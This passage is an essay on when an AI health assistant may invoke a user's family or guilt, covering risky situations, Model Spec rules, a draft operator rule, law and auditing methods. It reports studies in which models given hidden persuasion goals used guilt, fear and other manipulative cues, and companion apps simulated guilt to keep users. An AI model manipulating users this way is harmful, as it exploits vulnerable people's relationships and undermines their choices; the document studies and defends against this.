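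Mental Health First Aid International advises helpers to make sure that someone close to a suicidal adolescent knows about the danger if the adolescent is reluctant to seek help. If a 15-year-old in crisis is afraid of his father, the person told should be another adult.

### Estranged and dead relatives

When a user is estranged or bereaved, the problem often comes from an outdated note. Suppose the assistant saved "daughter, football" last spring, and since then the man's marriage has ended and he hasn't seen Ana for five months, or she has died. Reply C, "You said you want to keep up with Ana at football", would then be cruel, even though he did say it and once agreed to be reminded of it.

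Sometimes the user shows that a relationship has changed by putting a relative in the past tense, mentioning a custody hearing or a funeral, or no longer talking about someone he used to mention every week. Often there are no signs, because people don't update a health app when a family relationship breaks down. This is a good reason to let family notes expire after a few months unless the user renews them. Reply B, "What would make quitting worth it to you?", avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on an old note.

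An open question also suits people who have no close family. *Self-rated functioning in family, social, and social-life domains* found that young adults who thought their families functioned badly scored lower on the Reasons for Living Inventory, but the difference was no longer significant without the questions about family and children. Someone with a bad family life may have many other reasons to live, or to stop smoking.

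If the assistant learns that a relative has died, it should say it is sorry and turn off any reminders about that person. It shouldn't tell a widower that his wife would have wanted him to quit, because it never knew her and he can't ask her whether that is true. He may say it himself, though. Many bereaved people are glad to talk about the person they have lost, so the assistant shouldn't avoid her name once he has used it.

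### Depression with too much guilt

Excessive or inappropriate guilt is a symptom of major depression. On the view that guilt should fit the facts, a depressed person already feels too much of it, and even an accurate reminder can make it worse. A father who is well might read reply D, "You're Ana's father, so you should know that smoke at home harms children", and go outside to smoke. A depressed father might take it as more evidence that Ana deserves a better parent, and do nothing because he doesn't believe he can change.

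The usual signs are that a father blames himself for things he couldn't have controlled, makes sweeping statements such as "I ruin everything", or apologises to the assistant for wasting its time. The assistant shouldn't agree with him, and arguing that he is a wonderful father is not much better, because it can't know that. It can say that he is being very hard on himself, ask how long he has felt like this, and suggest one small thing he could do today. If he sounds hopeless, it should ask about suicide.

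A father who smokes still needs to know about secondhand smoke. The assistant can say, "Smoking outside, away from other people, protects anyone you live with," which tells him what to do without commenting on what kind of father he is.

### Eating disorders

An appeal to family can make a person with an eating disorder more secretive. If an assistant tells a young woman that her mother is heartbroken when she doesn't eat, she can relieve her guilt by eating or by hiding her uneaten food more carefully, and hiding it is much easier for her. Each meal may also become a test of whether she loves her mother, which makes eating harder.

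Praise that mentions family can also do harm. A weight-loss coach that writes "Your daughter would be so proud of you for losing two more kilos" may be encouraging a user who is starving. Warning signs include questions about hiding food or meals, the user's disgust at her own body, strict rules about what she may eat, exercise as a punishment for eating, and a target weight that is too low. An assistant that sees these signs should stop praising weight loss. It can say that it is worried about the user's health, ask whether she has fainted or had chest pain, urge her to see a doctor promptly, and ask whom she would feel able to tell.

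In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without other people noticing. The approved reply is sympathetic and rejects both the starving and the hiding, without mentioning how the user's family would feel. But it ends, "Can I suggest some alternative ways to get to what you want?" This user may want to become dangerously thin, so an offer of medical help would be a better ending.

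Families can still take part in treatment. Parents often have a central role in treating teenagers with anorexia, for example by taking charge of meals. Their role is to help with eating, and a good therapist doesn't use the parents' distress to shame the patient.

### Exhausted carers and people who feel like a burden

An assistant should not tell a woman caring for a mother with dementia to look after herself because her mother depends on her. She probably knows that already, and the message makes her own health one more duty to her mother and getting ill another way to fail her. If she mentions that she hasn't slept through a night for weeks, has cancelled her own appointments, or feels guilty for losing her temper, the assistant should ask about practical help, such as "Is there anyone, paid or unpaid, who could sit with her while you see the doctor?" It should also treat her health as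 worth protecting for her own sake.

The person she looks after may feel guilty too. *Self-perceived burden, perceived burdensomeness, and suicidal ideation in patients with chronic pain* cites studies in which 65% to 70% of stroke survivors, and more than 70% of people starting treatment for chronic pain, were troubled by a sense of being a burden. Among people with chronic pain, those who felt this way were more likely to report suicidal thoughts. The manipulative message in Marsfeldt and colleagues' table, "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family", looks even worse given that roughly two-thirds of stroke survivors might already believe something like it.

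Guilt appeals also make little sense when someone's illness is not his doing. A man who has had type 1 diabetes since he was nine did nothing to cause it, and his blood glucose can be high because of an infection or a faulty pump. If the assistant tells him that his children need him to take better care of himself, it accuses him of neglect that may not have happened. The assistant can get him to the next step faster by asking, "That reading is high. Do you know what might have caused it?" Even when behaviour did contribute to an illness, as when a smoker develops lung cancer, guilt can't undo it. He may still benefit from quitting, and the assistant can tell him how.

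### Family duty in different cultures

Experts in different countries disagree about how far to bring family into a conversation about suicide. In Jorm and colleagues' comparison, the Sri Lankan panel supported encouraging a suicidal person to consider how his death would affect the people he cares about, but support was much lower in at least three of the other panels. The panels from India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka wanted helpers to look for something important in the person's life that might reduce the immediate risk, such as attachment to his children. The English-speaking professionals were less willing than most to tell him he would be missed.

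These differences may be real, but they don't justify a separate rule for Sri Lankan users. The Sri Lankan panel had 14 members, all professionals, and none of the panels was writing advice for an AI. The three Asian panels that favoured looking for attachments also agreed that helpers shouldn't argue with a person about his suicidal thoughts. An assistant can also infer little about a user's family from his name or language. Mental Health First Aid Australia's *AMHFA Suicide and DSI Guidelines* (2023), written for people helping Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians, warns that communities differ in how they understand mental illness. The organisation's *Suicide First Aid Guidelines for People from Immigrant and Refugee Backgrounds* (2023) lists a strong feeling of being alone, even when surrounded by family or friends, as a warning sign.

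An assistant that assumes a woman is close to her family may tell her to discuss her treatment with the people she is trying to get away from. It can also err by assuming that everyone decides alone, and tell a woman "this is entirely your choice" when her husband's parents will decide whether she sees a doctor. Jorm and colleagues note that women from some backgrounds may not be allowed to make decisions about their health by themselves. Advice that ignores this restriction is useless to them, but simply accepting it may leave them without care.

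The assistant can avoid both mistakes by asking, "Does anyone else usually have a say in decisions about your health, and do you want them to have one in this?" The second half matters because the people who usually decide may not be the people the user would choose.

### Could this caution cost lives?

Some people are probably alive because somebody reminded them of their children at the right moment, though no trial shows how many. Most of the people on Ross and colleagues' panel who had been suicidal wanted helpers to say "you are loved and would be missed", and they know something about being suicidal that most professionals don't.

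This is a good argument against saying nothing, but a weaker one against asking a question such as "What has kept you going until now?", which gives a father every chance to think of his daughter. Some men, though, may be too low to think of anything. In the SuPr-10 study, acutely suicidal inpatients were less likely than most other groups to report inner reasons for staying alive, a category that included responsibility for others. Such a man may have no answer to the question, when a reminder might have helped. But the assistant would be guessing whether a reminder would help him or confirm his belief that he is a burden, and a wrong guess could be fatal. It would do better to help him reach someone who loves him, for instance by drafting a text to his sister: "Can you come over? I don't want to be alone tonight." She can then tell him herself that she would miss him.

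A second suspicion is that such rules mainly protect the developer, since a chatbot that gives out a hotline number is unlikely to embarrass the company. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the aims behind its rules. Yet the same document forbids replying with only a referral, which would probably be the easiest reply for a company to defend. A rule can also be right even if it suits the company. Leaving Ana out is for the user's benefit if the assistant then asks about his plan, keeps talking and helps him contact somebody, but it is for the company's benefit if the assistant just pastes in a crisis number and stops engaging.

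### When the assistant can't tell

Most cases will be uncertain. For example, the assistant may not know why a user sounds flat or hasn't mentioned his wife for a while. By default, it should not bring up any relative he hasn't mentioned in the current conversation, and should ask a question that is appropriate whatever the reason, such as "Is there anyone you'd like to involve in this?" If he names someone, the assistant can talk about that person as he describes them, without guessing what they feel.

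An app that sends scheduled reminders that mention family should pause them as soon as one of these signs appears, even if the user asked for them, because the next one may arrive on the day of a funeral. The app can tell the user that the reminders are off and let the user decide when to turn them back on.

The default doesn't apply when someone else is in danger. If a depressed man smokes beside his daughter, or an exhausted carer says she is afraid she will hit her mother, the assistant has to talk about the person at risk. It should explain the danger and what would reduce it today. It can do this without telling the user what a good father or daughter would do.

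## Writing the rule an assistant follows

An operator has to turn its decisions about such appeals into written instructions that a model can follow and a colleague can check. OpenAI's Model Spec is a useful starting point, though it is one developer's description of how its own models should behave, not an industry standard. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the models people use do not yet fully follow the spec.

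OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to judge situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The detailed rules and examples discussed here come from the October 2025 version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The older wording is probably still a good guide to OpenAI's position, but anyone copying a rule should check the current text first.

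### Steering and real-world ties

OpenAI (2025) forbids the assistant from steering a user in pursuit of its own agenda. It gives four examples of steering: psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. Reply E, "Ana will blame herself if you get ill", could well count as psychological manipulation. Selective emphasis is much broader, and a strict reading would forbid ordinary motivational interviewing.

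The words "of its own" narrow the ban a lot. If an insurer instructs the assistant to get users to quit, the agenda is the insurer's. OpenAI gives operators, which it calls developers, wide freedom to set the assistant's point of view. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI approves of the reply that does so, though it notes that the user may not know about the instruction. The company also promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or undermining human autonomy. That promise must limit operators at some point, but it doesn't include a definition of manipulation.

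Whether an operator can change a rule depends on which of five levels it belongs to. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Operators can override developer-level rules. Operators and users can both override user-level rules, but only with an explicit instruction. Guidelines are the lowest level, and even a hint can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

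The rule on real-world ties is a root rule. OpenAI added it in October 2025 to discourage language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and in August 2026 it clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. The assistant may not have a relationship with a user that undermines his capacity or desire for human ones. If he writes that he is lonely tonight, it may offer to talk but may not say it wishes it could hold him. If he asks whether to break up with someone, it should help him think it through and leave the decision to him.

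This rule protects a user's relationships from the assistant, but it doesn't stop the assistant from using those relationships to pressure him. Reply E doesn't draw the smoker away from Ana, and someone could defend it as a reminder of how much they matter to each other. An operator that wants to prohibit that pressure has to write the rule itself.

### A father who wants his vote challenged

The Model Spec example most like the smoker's case is about politics. A 41-year-old man with two young daughters and an interest in AI policy is thinking of voting for Candidate X, and asks the assistant to change his view. In the approved reply, the assistant says it can't tailor political persuasion to him. It then suggests what to look at on AI policy, adds what might interest him "as a parent with young daughters", and gives the general case that Candidate Y's supporters make. The assistant considers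 his daughters when choosing relevant information, but doesn't argue that a good father would vote for Y.

OpenAI rejects two other replies. One is a flat refusal, which doesn't help a man who wants to test his beliefs. The other argues directly that Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy. OpenAI objects that anyone could then get around the ban on targeted manipulation by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The assistant can't tell the father from a campaign worker who has typed in a father's details.

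A controlling husband could try the same trick with health by posing as his wife, describing her worries about the children, and asking for the message most likely to make her lose weight. But an assistant that refuses to write guilt trips for anyone would be of little use to him, so operators can deal with this without banning all tailored health advice.

The other reasons for caution about politics apply less to smoking. Voters disagree about which outcome would be good, and a company that swayed enough of them could decide an election, but quitting benefits nearly every smoker's health. OpenAI also permits most persuasion on request, so if a user says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind, it should try. The assistant should also make a proper attempt when a smoker writes "Talk me out of this cigarette", and it can mention Ana if he has brought her up.

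Part of the political rule should still apply to health. In another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant declines to write a letter that plays on the insecurities of the user's neighbour John to turn him against the mayor. Playing on a father's insecurities to make him quit uses the same method, though for a better purpose. The assistant should also follow the example of the approved reply to the father when a health decision depends largely on the patient's values, such as whether to have an optional operation. It can use what the patient has said about his family to choose which information to give, without arguing for one option on the family's behalf.

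### What OpenAI leaves undecided

Reply C, "You said you want to keep up with Ana at football. Does that still matter here?", closely resembles a reply that OpenAI approves. In OpenAI's example, a user who is sick of his job wants to resign tomorrow and asks for help with the letter. Before drafting it, the assistant reminds him that he has said saving for a home and having a stable income are top priorities, and it suggests other options. OpenAI allows this when a conversation seems to be going against the user's long-term goals. The assistant should raise the conflict briefly, accept his decision, and never become annoying or persistent. OpenAI says the aim is to clear up a possible misunderstanding, never to persuade him.

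But the man who wants to resign is about to act against his own plan, whereas the smoker has only asked about a cough. Another difference is that the reminder about savings concerns money and C concerns a child. OpenAI doesn't settle whether either difference matters. Its rule is a guideline, so context can override it. By default, the assistant should assume long-term goals that include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. Health isn't named, though quitting smoking could count as self-improvement.

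The problem with D, "You're Ana's father, so you should know that smoke at home harms children", is that the assistant learned about Ana while planning a party. The October 2026 version has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America, it explains how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. A note about a daughter is evidence that the smoker would want to know about secondhand smoke, but he may not want the assistant to quote the note back to him. If the assistant uses the note without mentioning it, though, he can't tell why he got that particular warning.

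OpenAI's example about drug use offers some help with tone, although neither of its two sample replies mentions the user's family. The user asks whether it is bad that he takes fentanyl twice a week. In the approved reply, the assistant explains the risk of overdose and addiction and suggests a healthcare provider or a support group. In the rejected reply, it apologises that it cannot in good conscience endorse his drug use.

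Even reply E is less firmly forbidden than one might expect. When a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, OpenAI wants the assistant to answer that it can't predict her response. By the same reasoning, the assistant can't predict that Ana will blame herself. But this example illustrates the rule against lying, which is user-level. An operator can therefore override it with an explicit instruction. The rule against gratuitous abuse, which would cover reply F, is also user-level.

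### A draft rule

The draft below covers these gaps. An operator could put it into an assistant's instructions and add details of local services.

1. Answer the user's question first. Raise a habit he didn't ask about at most once in a conversation.
2. You may give true and relevant health facts, including risks to other people, and ask an open question about his own reasons. You may talk about a relative he has mentioned in this conversation, using only what he has told you.
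3. Ask before you bring up a relative, a regret or something he said about himself in an earlier conversation. Tell him where you got it. A yes covers that person and that habit. Silence or a change of subject means no.
4. Never claim to know what a relative feels or will feel. Never tell him that he is failing someone or is a bad parent, partner or child, even if he asks you to be harsh.
5. Never use family, guilt or identity to keep him in the chat, sell him something or get more data from him.
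6. When you make a permitted appeal, offer one thing he could do today and tell him how to turn such reminders off. If he says stop, stop in every conversation.
7. If he shows signs of suicidal thoughts, abuse, bereavement, depression or an eating disorder, follow the separate rules for those situations instead. If someone else is in danger, explain the danger without waiting for permission.

A reviewer can't always tell from a message whether the assistant followed the third instruction, because the same sentence may be fine for a user who agreed to it and intrusive for one who didn't. The software should therefore keep a short record of each appeal to family, guilt or identity. It puts the five questions about fairness into a form that someone else can check, and adds the history of the appeal. This is how the record would look if the assistant sent C to the man with the cough:

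| Question | Entry for reply C |
|---|---|
| Who raised the relationship? | The user |
| In what setting? | A talk about quitting; he is now asking about a cough |
| Is the claim true? | He did say it, but it may no longer hold |
| Is it relevant? | Yes, since smoking affects how long he can run |
| Does it blame him? | No |
| Does it offer a next step? | No |
| How often has the assistant used it? | This is the first time |
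| How can he turn it off? | The message doesn't tell him |

The record shows two faults that are easy to miss in such a gentle sentence. C should come with an offer of help, such as a call with a stop-smoking service, and a way to opt out, such as "I can leave her out of this." The record, like the assistant's own notes, should leave out Ana's name, and the operator should delete the record after a fixed period.

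The entries also decide how to sort an appeal. The assistant may not make one that is untrue, blames the user or comes after he has said stop. If it would bring up a relationship from memory, it has to ask first. Applied to the six replies, the rule gives these results:

| Reply | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Quitting lowers your risk of lung cancer and heart disease…" | Allowed | It is true, relevant and about his own health |
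| B: "What would make quitting worth it to you?" | Allowed | He chooses the reason, or ignores the question |
| C: "You said you want to keep up with Ana at football…" | Ask first | The reason is his own, but it comes from an earlier conversation |
| D: "You're Ana's father, so you should know that smoke at home harms children." | Allowed without its opening | The warning is true and may protect a child; the opening scolds him and uses a note from party planning |
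| E: "Ana will blame herself if you get ill." | Forbidden | The assistant can't know this, and the guess puts pressure on him |
| F: "A good father would have quit by now." | Forbidden | It is false, and it judges his character |

C becomes an allowed reply if he mentions playing football with Ana in the same conversation, or has already asked for such reminders. People will probably argue most about D, since someone could reasonably say that a father who smokes beside his daughter deserves a sharp sentence. But "Smoke at home harms children, so if any live with you, smoking outside helps protect them" gives him the same warning, includes what he can do about it, and is also correct for a man whose daughter lives elsewhere.

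Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An operator that illustrated its rule only with F would make the same mistake, so it should include C and D, each with an approved and a rejected version.

### What an operator may change

Operators may always be more cautious than the draft. A clinic, for example, could ban all appeals to family. Operators may also choose the assistant's tone and the kinds of help it offers. A coaching service could ask for permission when people sign up, provided it names the relative and the habit, and could have the assistant ask B at the start of each session.

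Operators should not be able to waive the need for the user's permission, or let the assistant guess at a relative's feelings, conceal where a personal detail came from, or ignore a user's request to stop. They also should not be able to let it use family to sell things or keep people in the chat. Insurers and employers should keep family reminders off by default.

An operator that writes its own rule can also rewrite it, so somebody else has to enforce these limits. The obvious candidate is the company that makes the model, but OpenAI's rules cover the limits only in part. An operator can override the rules on lying and abuse, and it can also mark its instructions as confidential. A smoker who asks whether the app has orders to mention his daughter might then get no answer. OpenAI's root-level ban on the assistant pursuing revenue for its own sake mentions sales for OpenAI and other providers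 of language models, but a gum maker's sales target would reach the assistant as an ordinary operator instruction.

OpenAI keeps its root rules few, and says it adds one only when the whole range of developers and users needs it. A root ban on every appeal to family would fail that test. It would stop an assistant from reminding a smoker about his daughter when he has asked it to, and might stop it from helping a novelist write a manipulative aunt. A narrower ban could pass. It would forbid an assistant from inventing the feelings of a user's real relatives to influence him, or using those relatives to sell him something or keep him in the chat, which an honest business probably doesn't need to do.

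### Fixed rules and judgement

Some people would prefer to give a capable model a single instruction, such as "Help people and don't manipulate them", and trust it with the details. No rule-writer can foresee every family, and fixed rules sometimes produce silly results. Suppose the smoker writes that he has to be quick because Saturday football starts at ten. He hasn't mentioned Ana, so under the draft the assistant must ask before bringing her up, even though a friend would know he was playing with her.

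OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends explicit rules even for very capable models. Published rules let people tell whether a reply was intended or a mistake, and debate the rule itself. Intelligence also doesn't settle disagreements about values. A more capable model might read the smoker's mood better, but it couldn't calculate whether a machine should mention his daughter at all. OpenAI adds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. This is the strongest reason in the smoker's case, because the assistant can't work out by reasoning alone that Ana moved away in the spring.

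OpenAI combines fixed rules with defaults that people can change and what it calls decision rubrics, which list things to weigh when no mechanical rule will do. It compares its rules to a written constitution, which needs case law for situations the drafters didn't foresee. In the October 2026 version, it dropped most of its detailed instructions on style, which suggests it now trusts its models more with wording.

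A similar division suits appeals to family. The prohibitions and the duty to ask should be fixed, because a wrong guess can hurt someone and asking takes only one sentence. The model can judge whether a fact is relevant, when to mention it and how to phrase it. The man who is late for football may have to answer an unnecessary question, but that does little harm.

The first version of the rule will still have mistakes, since there is little experience to draw on. *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications* (Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues, 2025) reviews 92 studies of technology meant to persuade people to live more healthily. Sixty percent of the studies were purely conceptual, none assessed long-term effects, and few looked closely at consent, privacy or manipulation. The review recommends building ethical and legal guidelines from the bottom up.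 An operator can do this on a small scale by collecting the cases its rule handled badly and revising the rule at fixed intervals.

### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause significant harm to that person or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to have this effect.

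Reply E might count as a manipulative technique, because the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban include personalised messages that exploit an individual's vulnerabilities. But if E works, the man stops smoking, which is not a significant harm. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely even when a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. If subliminal messages can pass this test, a well-meant guilt trip in plain words probably can too. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a stricter view.

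If a man feels terrible for one evening after reading E, his distress would probably not meet the threshold of significant harm either. Repeated messages like E to someone who is suicidal could easily meet it. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban might protect a teenager or a user with severe depression, but it has the same threshold.

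European consumer law is stricter about sales. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to use undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and leads them to make a purchase or similar decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban applies even without significant harm to the consumer's health or finances. So asking "Are you giving up on Ana?" on a cancellation page is legally riskier than using E in a chat about cigarettes.

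American state laws on chatbots mostly deal with disclosure, suicidal users and children. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An ordinary health assistant probably falls outside this definition, but a coach that has a name and a personality and asks about Ana every week comes close. If the law applied, the coach's operator would need a procedure for responding to suicidal users and would have to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human, but the coach could still send E.

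California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties on companion chatbots and adds protections for minors. Another California law, AB 489, forbids AI systems to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Utah limits how operators of mental health chatbots may use people's data, including for advertising. Illinois doesn't let AI conduct therapy. Its law covers behavioural as well as mental health, so an operator should get legal advice before offering motivational interviewing to smokers there.

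Washington State's HB 2225, due to take effect in January 2027, requires operators of companion chatbots to take measures against certain techniques for keeping minors engaged, including simulated distress, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave. Companion apps have given several replies of this kind when users said goodbye. The requirement does not cover telling an adult that his daughter will blame herself for his smoking, so an operator's lawyers might well approve reply E even though the draft rule forbids it.

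## Checking whether the assistant follows the rule

Reply E, "Ana will blame herself if you get ill", is probably legal in most places, so an operator that forbids it can't rely on a regulator to notice when its assistant says it anyway. The operator has to check for itself, by measuring propensity (how often a model uses a given kind of appeal) and efficacy (how far the appeal changes what people believe or do). These correspond roughly to process harm and outcome harm. The largest study to measure both found that one predicts the other poorly.

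### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people. Each experiment covered one country (Britain, the United States or India) and one subject (public policy, finance or health). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that mostly favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The model also had instructions to use manipulative cues in half of these chats, and not to deceive anyone or make things up in the other half. Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

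The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, unfairly blaming or disparaging another group, making the user doubt the people and institutions around him, and making him doubt his own perception. Their definition of a guilt appeal includes making someone feel that he is behaving badly by not doing something, so it would cover replies E and F.

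In the policy chats, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when its instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The second figure is more worrying for an ordinary operator, because an insurer is unlikely to tell its assistant to make users feel guilty but may well tell it to get people to quit. However, this figure is not an estimate for health assistants. The researchers counted cues only in the policy chats because they had tested their counting method only on that subject.

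To measure efficacy, they looked among other things at people who began on the opposite side and asked how many switched:

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and policy, the instruction to manipulate made little difference to how many people switched, although in policy it more than tripled the share of replies with cues. Health showed the weakest effects overall. The model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and it was worse at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way. The model told to use cues got more people to switch, but neither version made people significantly more willing to pay for what they had chosen or to consult an adviser about it.

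The health result is hard to apply to smoking. Participants chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, which is a much smaller decision than giving up nicotine and didn't involve their families. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive, so the model was compared with a stronger baseline. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

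Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. The finding on guilt and fear fits the evidence that blame can backfire, but these are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when users were already resisting. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

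An operator needs to measure both how often the assistant makes forbidden appeals (propensity) and how much it changes people's choices (efficacy), because an assistant that rarely makes such appeals may still influence those choices. Quit rates after six months measure efficacy, so the rest of the audit measures propensity.

### Writing the test conversations

An auditor can take each line of the rule, write conversations that might lead a model to break it, and record the right outcome for each conversation before running any of them. Several can involve the man with the cough. In one, he asks about the cough while the assistant has a note that reads "daughter, football". In another, he asks the assistant to be merciless. In a third, he says "Stop mentioning her" and comes back a week later wanting a cigarette. The auditor should also write conversations in which he is suicidal, newly divorced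 or about to cancel his subscription.

Some tests should penalize the assistant for not mentioning the user's family. If the user has asked for reminders about Ana, the assistant should give them, and if he smokes in the kitchen while his children eat, it should tell him about the danger to them. Without such tests, an assistant that never mentions anyone's family would get a perfect score.

Most of the test conversations should be long. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent appeared mainly in the later turns, so a test that stops after one reply would miss much of this behavior. Such a test also can't detect nagging. The simulated user should hesitate and object, and some tests should continue in a new conversation.

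The auditor should test the finished product with the operator's own instructions. Yue and colleagues gave two models extra instructions, such as to steer the user towards an option or keep the conversation going. These instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for emotional blackmail by 0.36 on a ten-point scale, while instructions to respect the user's autonomy lowered them by 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction made much difference to how well the simulated users resisted. A good result for one model with neutral instructions is therefore weak evidence about a gum maker's product built on another model.

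Simulated users help find faults and compare versions, but they are a poor basis for estimating what real users get. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of replies with cues rose from 8.8% to 22.3% in the condition where the tested model was given only a hidden goal. The share was 1.9% when the tested model's only instruction was to help the simulated user decide. The comparison with real participants isn't exact, since the researchers could prompt the tested model more aggressively when no real person was involved.

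### With and without Ana in memory

The auditor should run each conversation twice, once with family facts in the assistant's memory and once without, keeping everything else the same. If 3% of replies break the rule with the facts and 0.5% without them, the memory causes most of the violations. A model's answers vary between runs, so the auditor should repeat each version several times. A third version with a neutral fact, such as that the user grows tomatoes, would show whether the violations come from family facts or from any personal detail.

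A simple way to do this is to add a summary of the user's past conversations to the model's instructions, as *Tailored to you* (2026) did. That experiment also told the model not to say that it had the summary. An auditor should leave that line out, because the draft rule requires the assistant to say where it got a personal detail. Reading a sample of the tests by hand, as *Know It, Act on It* (2026) did with 100 scenarios, also helps to check that a reply that uses the memory would look noticeably different from one that doesn't.

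Paired tests can also show whether users like the result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with their own stored memories and one without. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions pushed the model to bring in personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory changed the answer a lot, and the study wasn't about family appeals. But the results give an operator no reason to assume that users will prefer a reply that mentions Ana.

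### Labelling the replies

A few hundred tests with several runs each produce more text than most teams can read, so auditors use an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's replies. A judge's choices can differ from those of users. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge based on GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memories in 67.2% of the comparisons where users had a clear preference, while the users chose it in 45.0%. It would therefore be a mistake to use a judge to predict which reply the smoker would like better.

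Narrow questions are safer, such as whether the reply states what a relative feels or will feel, whether the user mentioned that relative in the current conversation and, if not, whether the user had agreed to hear about them. To answer the last question, the judge needs the record of what the user agreed to. If the test is about repetition, the judge also needs the earlier conversations.

A common mistake is for the judge to flag every mention of family. "Keep the nicotine gum where Ana can't reach it" is ordinary safety advice if the smoker has just mentioned her, but a judge told to look for "family pressure" may well flag it. The same judge may pass "It would be a lot for an eight-year-old to carry", which makes the same appeal as reply E in gentler words. Giving the judge pairs of examples that differ in one respect helps with both errors. For instance, reply C is allowed after the smoker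 has said yes but forbidden after he has said stop.

### Checking the judge against people

Akbulut and colleagues show how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on the test examples. Their judge was correct on 94.8% of a set of clear cases that outside experts had labelled, and on 57.3% of a harder set that people without that expertise had labelled. The harder set contained only replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it had no easy negatives. Neither figure is the accuracy to expect on everyday replies.

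People also disagreed with each other. On a small sample, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay reviewers. If people can't agree on what counts as a guilt appeal, there is no settled answer to check the judge against. At least two people should label each reply separately, and where they often disagree, the operator should rewrite the rule before adjusting the judge. People would probably agree more on "Does it say what Ana feels?" than on "Is it manipulative?", but an operator would have to test that too.

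### From flagged replies to the true rate

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies and 2% of them break the rule. The judge catches 85% of the violations and wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable replies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Follows the rule | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 464 | 9,536 | 10,000 |

Of the 464 flagged replies, 170 (37%) are real violations. The judge isn't especially bad, but acceptable replies outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the violations do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which uses a language model to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its content rules. If one item in a thousand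 breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

The operator sees only the flagged rate, 4.64%, which is more than twice the true one. It can work backwards if it knows how often the judge errs. Call the true rate *t*. The judge flags 85% of the violations and 3% of everything else, so the flagged rate is 0.85*t* + 0.03(1 − *t*), or 0.03 + 0.82*t*. Solving for *t* gives:

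true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.0464 − 0.03) ÷ (0.85 − 0.03) = 0.02

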